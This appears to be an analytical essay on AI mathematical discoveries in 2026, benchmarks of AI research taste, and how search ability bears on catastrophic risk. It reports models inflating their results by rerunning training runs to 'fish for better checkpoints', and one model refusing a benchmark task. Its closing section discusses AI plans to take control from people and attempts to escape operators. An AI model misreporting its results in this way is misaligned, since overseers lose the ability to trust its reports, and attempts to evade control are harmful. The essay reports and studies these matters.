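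Checking a curve's rank is much easier than finding the curve. The research group Epoch AI had challenged AI to find a curve with a rank of at least 30. Its *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* requires the five whole numbers that define the curve and the x-coordinates of 30 independent points. A program calculates each y-coordinate and rejects the answer if any of them isn't rational. It must also check that the points are independent. Mathematicians can do this by calculating a number for each pair of points and arranging the results in a square table, whose determinant is zero if any point depends on the others. Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* gives a determinant of about 5.5 × 10^39 for the 31 points of a later record. Because this isn't zero, the rank is at least 31. Showing that it is exactly 31 requires assuming two conjectures.

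### From 29 to 32 in two months

On 20 August 2026, a curve with a rank of at least 30 appeared on the leaderboard, credited to Anthropic's model Claude, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell. Three days later they added one with a rank of at least 31. Bischoff reports in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell knew the field well and gave an unreleased version of Claude a fairly simple prompt. The prompt, which Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reproduces, defines rank, states the task and specifies the answer's format, but doesn't suggest a method. Spektrum adds that it would be interesting to know what preparatory work they had done, such as training the model on the problem.

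People soon took the record back. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026) reports that Ritik Jain and Samuel Li found several more curves of rank at least 31, which were simpler by one standard measure. Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li then found one of rank at least 32, and the mathematics account theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on 17 October that they had "the record again". University of Zagreb's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the 32 independent points, most with y-coordinates of more than 50 digits.

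Epoch AI had hoped that an AI would need a useful new idea to reach rank 30, but it is unclear whether it did. *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026) notes that, before the summer of 2026, every known curve with a rank above 24 came from the K3 surface that Elkies had used. The curves found with Claude do not belong to the family described in that paper, so they did not come from a more thorough search of that family, though the method may not have been new. As of August, Alpöge and Howell had not revealed how they found the curves. They may have used another way of slicing the same surface, a different surface or something else entirely.

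The record rose by one in the 18 years to August 2024 and by three in the 58 days to 17 October 2026, which is remarkably fast whatever the method was. In 2024 Quanta Magazine said it was clear that finding higher ranks would take new ideas. If the searchers used no new ideas, much of the earlier delay came from the difficulty of using known ones well. To tell how much new ideas, better choices and more computation each contributed, mathematicians would need a description of the method and a count of the curves tested.

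The highest rank that infinitely many curves are known to reach did not rise as quickly. According to *An elliptic K3 surface*, it was still 19 in August 2026. Elkies and Klagsbrun would need infinitely many curves of rank at least 22 to contradict the strongest evidence that ranks have a limit. The new searches had found more extreme individual curves, but the theory of where such curves come from had not advanced as much.

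### The Erdős problems and their denominators

We can judge a system's successes better when we know how many problems it tried. The largest public test has used problems from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them before his death in 1996. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, which by the summer of 2026 listed more than 1,200, over half of them still unsolved.

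Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* gives several reasons for AI's success with them. Most of the problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do better than in other areas. They also vary widely in difficulty, so a system with uneven abilities will probably solve some. Bloom had gathered questions scattered over hundreds of papers and worked out what the ambiguous ones should mean. Many of the problems were obscure, and people were still making progress on them without much help from AI. Between January 2024 and August 2025, Bloom's site changed 111 problems from open to solved, although some of the solutions were years old.

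Google DeepMind took part in two systematic attempts at these problems in 2026. OpenAI tried a broader set of open problems and released the results, including the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on 6 October. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports how many problems OpenAI attempted.

| Attempt | Open problems tried | New solutions | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
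| Google DeepMind and others, January 2026 | About 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 families of results | About 9%, counting each family once |

The sets of problems were different, so the rising percentages don't measure how fast the systems improved. Even the October model left most of its problems unsolved. It may be able to solve more, because OpenAI mostly used a single prompt and an average of only three hours of computation for each solution found. By one ranking, the model solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, so it wasn't solving only easy ones.

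The May attempt cost a few hundred dollars per problem. If this means $300 for each problem tried, each of the nine solutions cost about $12,000. A mathematics department might find that cheap, since it can ignore the 344 failures. A search that needed a clinical trial to detect each failure could not work this way.

The January attempt also found nine solutions that people had already published and forgotten, more than twice as many as it produced itself. A proof checker can confirm that an argument is valid, but not that it is new. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two enthusiasts in their early twenties, thought GPT-5.2 had solved Problem 333, until someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. Ten days later they obtained a solution to Problem 728 that nobody could find in the literature.

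Price asked a chatbot for a solution, gave that solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to criticise, and repeated this until the answer looked right. This resembles the search with five points, except that the evaluator is a chatbot, which can be wrong. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool that certifies each logical step, to be sure of the proof of Problem 728. Not everybody takes this precaution, and Bloom complains of 100- to 200-page papers in which an AI both wrote and checked the proof, and which no human has read or will read.

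The wording of the request also seems to matter. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made the problems sound easier than they were. Gómez-Serrano thought AlphaEvolve did better with encouragement such as "You can do this", though he didn't know why. OpenAI's October prompt told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open. Since none of these messages contains any mathematics, some failures may happen because a model stops early or makes little attempt at a problem it could have solved.

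A company that announces its successes can choose which problems to mention. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, removed this choice by setting ten research questions that people had recently solved but not yet published. Anonymous experts graded the answers. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* reports that in the results of 10 June 2026, none of the four systems reached the standard of a top human mathematician. Some gave false references even after being told to check them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was the only entry from a major company, and the other three came from university groups. Google's specialised system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos did not take part. The test is good evidence about those four systems in June, but OpenAI's October results came from a later model that was not in the test.

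### New ideas, known ideas or many attempts

Kruel and Djajadikerta would expect AI to do well on problems that existing concepts can solve and badly on problems that need a new one. We can use the most famous results of 2026 to test this only if we can tell where the ideas behind them came from.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, looks most like a case of many attempts. It concerns functions built from polynomials that turn one list of numbers into another. At each point, a determinant measures how much the function stretches space nearby. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can reverse the first. In July 2026 Alpöge announced that an Anthropic model had found a counterexample. A counterexample is straightforward to check by calculating the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output.

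The mathematician Andrew Blumberg says in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that the result tells us essentially nothing except that there are many polynomials, which machines can check more easily than people can. But no machine could check them all. Three polynomials in three variables, with no term above the seventh degree, have 360 coefficients between them. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 combinations. A successful search must have had some way to choose which polynomials to try, though it needn't have involved a new mathematical concept.

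The unit distance problem is a clearer case of combining known ideas in a new way. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a plane can be one unit apart. The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 give four such pairs. Squashing the square into two equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Most mathematicians believed him, but on 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample.

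The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also quotes his remark that the model relied on "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". Yet in 80 years people had not put that mathematics together in this way, perhaps partly because they expected the conjecture to be true. Mathematicians improved the result within weeks, and four of them used related techniques to disprove a version of another conjecture by Erdős.

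The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, part of OpenAI's October release, is harder to classify. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs for which its value is 0) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter all lie in a vertical strip, and Riemann proposed that they lie exactly on its centre line. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker statement that they stay at least a fixed distance from the edges of the strip. Before this proof, mathematicians could guarantee only a gap that shrinks towards nothing higher up the strip.

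Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, recognised many of the ideas in the October proof. He says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had toyed with these ideas but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. If he is right, people could have solved a famous problem with existing ideas but failed to find the right combination.

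On 20 November, Alpöge published a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Delo's *Že med študijem je sanjal, da bo nekoč dokazal Riemannovo hipotezo* reports that Alpöge started in early October and spent a month developing mathematical constructions with Claude. Topontiki.gr's *Πώς η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη έλυσε το πιο διάσημο μαθηματικό πρόβλημα* (2026) says his years of preparation helped him steer the model. But he wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and he admits he doesn't yet understand all the mathematics in the proof. Because he has not disclosed his prompts or the computing power he used, nobody else can tell how much of the work was his or how many attempts failed.

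Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* describes a common view among mathematicians that this is "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone. The case doesn't show what Claude would have done with an ordinary user. Only a month earlier, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050, which shows how badly experts can misjudge how far away a discovery is.

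According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao had also said in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Keating's first impression was that the full proof took a completely different approach from the October one. If Tao was right, the 17 million lines contain the kind of thing Kruel thought intelligence could not produce on demand, but mathematicians have not yet been able to identify it. Alpöge's short outline of the argument made no sense to experts, and The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

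A human proof may also exist. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who were still working through it in late November. If the draft is correct, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis will join Merton's list of discoveries that more than one searcher made independently, and AI will have brought it forward by months rather than decades.

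## How well AI chooses where no program can check the answer

No program can check a research project, a business plan or an idea for a drug in the way that Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anybody understood it. People choosing among such projects, plans or ideas have to rely on evaluations that are sometimes wrong, such as a colleague's opinion, a language model's rating or a small preliminary experiment. Scientists use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results. In 2026 several groups tried to measure how much of it AI systems have.

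### What an unreliable evaluator costs

Suppose the true values of many research proposals follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A judge scores each proposal at its true value plus an error. The errors also follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of s, and are independent of the true values and of one another.

The scores have a variance of 1 + s², but only 1 of this comes from real differences between proposals. A proposal's expected true value is therefore its score divided by 1 + s². Let M(n) be the expected highest value among n draws from the standard bell curve. Because the errors spread the scores out, the highest of n scores is on average M(n) × √(1 + s²). Dividing this by 1 + s² gives the expected true value of the proposal with the highest score:

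M(n) / √(1 + s²).

| Number of proposals | Perfect judge (s = 0) | Judge with s = 1 | Judge with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 2.17 |

A judge with error s = 2 picks the better of two random proposals 65% of the time. But when it chooses from 10,000 proposals, its pick has an expected value of only 1.72, while a perfect judge choosing from 100 gets 2.51. The unreliable judge would need more than 50 million proposals to match that. Halving its error, from 2 to 1, helps slightly more than giving it 100 times as many proposals.

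Judging each proposal four times and averaging the scores halves the error, provided the errors are independent. Suppose there is time for 400 judgments and the standard deviation of the judge's error is twice that of the proposals' true values (s = 2). Judging 100 proposals four times each then gives a choice with an expected value 1.77 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.33 for judging 400 proposals once each. Repetition doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

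Consistent mistakes can even make a larger search give a worse result. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 has a feature that adds 10 to its score but nothing to its value. A set of 100 proposals usually contains none with this feature, and the proposal that a judge with s = 2 scores highest has an expected value of about 1.0. A set of 10,000 contains about ten, one of them almost always scores highest, and the expected value of the judge's choice falls to about 0.7.

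A more capable system might both propose better candidates and judge them better. For the judge with s = 2, raising the average value of the candidates by 0.6 improves the final choice as much as increasing their number from 100 to 10,000. So measurements of AI's research taste need to cover both how well it proposes candidates and how well it judges them.

### How well models judge research proposals

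Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested only the evaluator. They asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research, let them discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only judgments in which the researchers reported strong confidence. They estimated that researchers agree with each other on 77% of the 92 remaining pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60%, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, chance could move the model's figure by about ten percentage points either way.

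A gap of 17 points can matter a great deal when there are many candidates. A judge picks the better of two random proposals with probability

1/2 + arctan(1/s) / π,

so 60% corresponds to an s of about 3.1 and 77% to an s of about 0.9. If these were the rates at which Fable 5 and a researcher recognised the truly better proposal, the model's favourite out of 100 proposals would be only about as good as the researcher's favourite out of four. This calculation is generous to the researchers, because agreeing with one another doesn't make them right.

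Experts sometimes misjudge ideas. In an earlier comparison, they rated ideas from language models above human ones, but *rTaste* (2026) reports that this advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. Comparing choices with experimental results would therefore be a more reliable test of taste.

### Choosing experiments for a given problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 language models and 24 human experts on eight AI development tasks, including selecting training data and adapting an existing model. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In each task, the model or expert described an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on one H100 (a chip for training AI) and reported the result. The model or expert then designed the next experiment,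 and this continued until the model or expert had used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours had passed. Since the same agent did all the programming, differences in the results came mainly from how the models and experts chose and interpreted experiments.

At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the human baseline. Their compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half the expert's computing time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because a model's multipliers on different tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed its multiplier. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5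 and $9,123 with an expert.

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be right if progress slows during a run. For example, suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 whenever computing time doubles, from 0.9 after 20 hours to 1.0 after 40. A model that always scores 0.1 more reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and ends at 1.1. It has a compute multiplier of 2, but its final result is only 10% better. The multiplier matters to someone in a hurry, but someone who wants the best possible result would care more about the final score.

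This comes close to testing whether greater intelligence leads to better choices, since the models had equal budgets and other tests had already measured their capability. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the multipliers with the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 166 on this index. Since December 2025 the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, compared with every 15.7 points before then. On tasks of this kind, more capable models therefore choose experiments much more efficiently, though companies may also have trained the newer ones on similar work.

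The study also gives some evidence about how far thinking can replace experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 had a higher multiplier when it generated more text. In one version, it had to keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it produced 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or the experiment finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon the experiment. Its estimated efficiency was 38% higher than before, although the confidence interval includes zero improvement.

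In another test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results of the same run. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to use computing time to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' errors were about halfway between those of a simple rule that always predicts the last score and the smallest error that random variation in training would allow.

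The best experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling real improvements from chance. They used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

Few of the successful ideas were very original. A language model sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by whether they tuned a known recipe, combined known components, changed at least one component or invented a new one. It classed none as inventions. The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% changed a component. So the models beat people at research in which neither found an unknown unknown, and perhaps neither had to.

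### Does choosing experiments count as taste?

Jaffe and Sherburn include picking interesting problems in their definition of research taste, but say their tasks don't test it. Other researchers think the missing parts matter most. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had objected to earlier automatically scored tests. They argued that agents can't find hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question or recognise a failed approach just by raising a score. In their view, a high compute multiplier shows skill at optimisation, which is only part of what researchers do.

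In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators likewise distinguishes between taste in easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify research. The creator also doubts that training on one hard-to-verify benchmark helps much on others, since models would probably be much stronger by now if it did.

The objection is partly about terminology, because choosing good experiments is valuable whatever it is called. But part of it can be tested. If skill at optimisation carries over to the rest of research, the models that did well in TasteVal should also pick good questions, find promising approaches and drop bad ones.

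### Good designs for less valuable questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) let models choose the question as well as the method. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts, and together they produced more than 260 usable proposals. As examples of good taste, Hall and Myers gave the models summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, Hall's PhD advisor. They called the test SnyderBench.

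Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which proposal would teach people more about something important.

The older models usually suggested simple comparisons, such as between states that had adopted a policy and states that hadn't, though these states may differ in many other ways. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all leading models released since January 2026 did better than Snyder, because they had learned to look for natural experiments, in which circumstances separate otherwise similar cases almost by chance. In very close elections, for example, the places where a party barely won should resemble those where it barely lost.

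The graders mostly still preferred Snyder's published questions, but human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Graders can favor the published questions overall without reliably identifying which ones are better. For example, if each grader independently prefers the published question in 60% of pairs, two graders will agree on only 52% of pairs, barely more than chance.

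Hall and Myers offer two explanations. Models may not yet have learned what makes a political question important, or the quality of such a question may not be a meaningful concept. They suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person thought of it. If so, a superintelligence would have no standard of quality to aim for. Research questions also can't be scored against later events the way forecasts can.

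The result about designs has limits as well. Many of Snyder's papers were decades old, and the models could draw on methods that had become common since. Snyder had also carried out his studies, while the graders saw only plans from the models. A design that depends on a natural experiment may look convincing as a plan but fail when somebody examines the data.

### From a broad direction to a concrete approach

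*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written research proposals with papers that people published between January and August 2026, instead of asking people which ideas they preferred. AI agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals using the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. A language model judged whether a proposal and a paper shared a problem, motivation, approach or research plan, and rarer matches counted for more.

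Human researchers rarely have exactly the same idea, so Zhong and colleagues also measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The agents reached about 26% of this human level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas.

The agents' broad directions were closer to people's. Zhong and colleagues analysed one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in detail in one area, automated research, and labelled each document with its tasks and methods. The human papers used 200 tasks and 268 methods, but only 2,871 of the 53,600 possible pairs. When the agents had assigned topics and could read one another's proposals, they took up most of the same tasks and methods. They used 3,441 pairs, more than people did, but these covered only about half of the human work when common pairs were given more weight.

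Proposals for the same problem could differ greatly. Some language models consist of many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few at a time. Loading an expert from storage is slow. In one 2026 paper, researchers retrained the component that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One proposal by the model Qwen3.8-27B was instead to leave the network unchanged and predict which experts it would need next. Another proposal by the same model contained the paper's idea.

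Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI's main weakness is turning a research direction into a concrete approach. Their evidence is uneven. The AI proposals matched far fewer human approaches than human problems, but so did other human papers, because an approach is more specific than a problem. Llama 4 Scout reached roughly a third of the human level for problems, motivations, approaches and plans alike. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results fit the conclusion better, since it matched a small share of the human problems and almost none of the research plans.

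A proposal that resembles no human paper could still be excellent, so eleven reviewers rated 192 documents without knowing their source. Half were proposals and half were papers from 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 50 for expected success and the papers 71. The gap was 15 points for proposals that matched a paper and 26 for those that didn't, so the unusual proposals seemed less promising on average. Some of these still did well, and a reviewer mistook one for a published paper.

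These ratings are imperfect evidence too. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 86% of reviews of the agents' proposals and 39% of reviews of the human papers, so they may have rated the proposals lower for that reason. The papers also had an advantage because researchers seldom publish ideas that failed when tried, and the agents' ideas were untested. Matching human research is a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched few but scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution.

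Zhong and colleagues made the populations up to 17 times larger, but even with more proposals, the matches levelled off well below the human level. This suggests that the limit lay in the generators, which kept proposing similar things. The study can't show how far a stronger generator would get, because most of its six models were small, none were among the best of 2026, and each agent had only 20 steps to search the literature and write.

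### Agents that stick with a failing approach

Research also involves deciding whether to continue. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2026 with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the research question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked people who had written those papers to review what it wrote. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables was built to handle.

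Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing credits. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, except with one software bug. The human authors were impressed by some of this work and recognised several of their own early ideas in the agents' plans. But they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

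The agents began with promising hypotheses but dropped them after small tests. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six hand-designed signals, found that none worked well, and concluded that no useful signal was available inside the model. A reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap".

A small experiment is an unreliable way to evaluate a hypothesis, and its negative results can mislead as much as its positive ones. Suppose an agent thinks a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true. It runs a test that would detect a true effect only 30% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time. A negative result should lower the probability only to 42%, which is little reason to abandon the hypothesis. A negative result from a larger test that detects 90% of true effects would lower it to about 10%.

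After dropping the better ideas too early, the agents held on to the weaker ones too long. They could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the approach, even though both finished with more than half of their model budget left. When a more lenient reviewing program recommended accepting early drafts, both agents trusted it too much.

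Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. They add that two bad papers are not enough to confirm this, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own solutions. The team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguished intelligence from power. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that their well-known position on superintelligence could have influenced the study. A reader of the essay objected that the study tested the model together with its surrounding software, which helps an agent manage its time and goals. The team had repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw almost all the same failures,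 which makes it less likely that one piece of software caused them.

### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that gave agents a clearer target. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method for language models that would beat a strong existing one. People had recently published such a method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither AI model had seen that paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the limit in TasteVal.

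GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous assessment. But it made training slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye accounted for this. GPT-5.6 Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated almost identical training runs, so random variation gave them a few better scores to choose from. If ten runs of a method differ only by chance, the best will score on average 1.54 standard deviations above the method's real performance. The models' reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The experts in TasteVal had also repeated experiments, but they did so to measure random variation.

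Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training, but they didn't match its results either. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the published method and gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when given the paper's text. These agents had the right option and still failed to carry it out well or recognise its value, so a shortage of ideas can't be the whole explanation.

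The test covers one discovery, and a model might do better with another. People also chose that discovery after it had succeeded. Most human researchers who spent 3,000 GPU-hours on the same problem might have found nothing comparable.

### Doing a research group's ordinary work

Epoch AI also tried models on jobs its staff do regularly. According to Mantell and Stewart, the first round gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results as they would grade human work. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average.

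*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Their rough tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of raw capability, did not predict this gap.

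In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This error is consistent, so asking the same model to judge its work again wouldn't remove it. These results reflect a single organisation's standard, but models also failed to look beyond a first attempt in the shadow evaluations.

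### Why the results differ

The studies gave the models very different amounts of help.

| Study | What the researchers fixed | What the AI had to choose | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn) | The problem and the score | Experiments | 20 models, of which Claude Opus 5.5 did best |
| SnyderBench (Hall and Myers) | The field and the type of study | Question and design | 19 models, up to Claude Fable 5.2 |
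| IdeaTaste (Zhong and colleagues) | The field and its literature | Problem and approach | Six models, mostly small |
| Shadow evaluations (Kirgis and colleagues) | The question | Approach, evidence and when to change course | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Training method (Owen and Bye) | The goal and the score to beat | A new method and its tests | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, then newer models |
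| Epoch's own work (Hong) | The task and the employee standard | How to do the work | Six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |

Models did best when people had already decided what to work on and the models quickly received accurate scores for their choices. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In SnyderBench, models did well at design, for which the field has fairly clear standards, and worse at choosing questions, on which even the human graders disagreed.

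The tests also compared models with different human standards. In TasteVal, models competed with experts who had 40 hours of computing and invented nothing. The test with the training method compared models with a successful published invention. A model could outperform the experts and still fall far short of the invention, even though both tests had a numerical score.

Differences between models explain some of the conflict. Claude Opus 4.8, which failed in the shadow evaluations, had a compute multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, so it was slightly worse than the experts even where there was a clear score. Opus 5.5 might have done better on the two open questions. But model differences don't explain all of the conflict. Fable 5.1 had an estimated multiplier of 1.68 but still abandoned the published training method, and Fable 5.2 fell short of the employee standard at Epoch in the same month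 that Hall and Myers reported that recent models succeeded at study design.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested one of these explanations by hiding the score in four of their tasks. They told the models that a score existed but not how it was calculated, and removed access to the validation data. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

Both models usually responded by building their own evaluators. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0, the more capable model, tended to build the better evaluator, but it too lost about half of its efficiency. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never attempted these versions, so nobody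 knows whether people would have lost as much.

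## How much better than human must search be to matter for catastrophic risk?

Whether a more capable searcher could cause or prevent a catastrophe depends partly on how good its choices have to be. It might need the best option, any option good enough to work, or only a better option than its opponents find.

Suppose two teams choose from the same million designs. One examines 100 at random and the other examines 1,000, and both perfectly judge the designs they examine.

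| Aim | Chance for the team that examines 100 | Chance for the team that examines 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the single best design | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Find a design in the top 2% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| Find a better design than the other team | 9% | 91% |

The larger team will almost certainly miss the best possible design, and it has only a small advantage if any good design will do. But it usually wins a direct competition, because the best of the 1,100 designs the teams examine is ten times as likely to come from the larger team as from the smaller one. It wins just as often when the designs differ little in value, so a win may be worth a lot or almost nothing.

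A plan to take control away from people has to be good enough to work against opponents who are also searching, but it doesn't have to be the best possible plan.

### Better imperfect heuristics than ours

Most of the limits set by computational hardness apply to finding the best option or guaranteeing a good one in every case. Aaronson (2017) points out in *P ?= NP* that machines could defeat humanity without doing either, since they would need only imperfect heuristics that are better than ours. But he also wrote in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* that if P ≠ NP, robots that overtake us will no more have a general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery than we do today.

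Aaronson thinks experience exaggerates how often heuristics find a good enough answer, because people rarely attempt searches they believe to be hopeless. Cryptographers deliberately create such searches. With a well-designed cipher, a key with 127 of its 128 binary digits right is as useless as any other wrong key, so only the exact key is good enough. Making the key ten digits longer takes the defender very little extra effort and cancels a thousandfold advantage in the attacker's speed. An opponent who can choose the problem may therefore be able to choose one on which nobody's heuristics work. But a cipher protects only the data it encrypts, and the attacker can look for a way around it.

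A player with better heuristics can also lose to one with greater resources. Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero when it had 30 times as much time, and people start with nearly all the world's laboratories, factories and legal authority. A machine may need better heuristics than ours to defeat humanity, but they would not always be enough.

### When small advantages compound

Gwern argues that a small advantage on one task can have large consequences. If a shipping company's profit is 3% of its revenue, cutting its costs by 2% raises the profit by nearly two thirds. Advantages can also build up over repeated contests. The 2016 chess program Komodo should score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, based on their ratings. If no games were drawn, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

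A player with a smaller advantage needs many more games to win a match reliably. A player who wins 51% of games wins only 52% of five-game matches, but 74% of 1,001-game matches and 98% of 10,001-game matches.

The player also has to survive the losses. A gambler who wins 60% of even-money bets but stakes everything each time has a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets. An AI system is in a similar position if its operators would shut it down after one failed attempt to escape their control.

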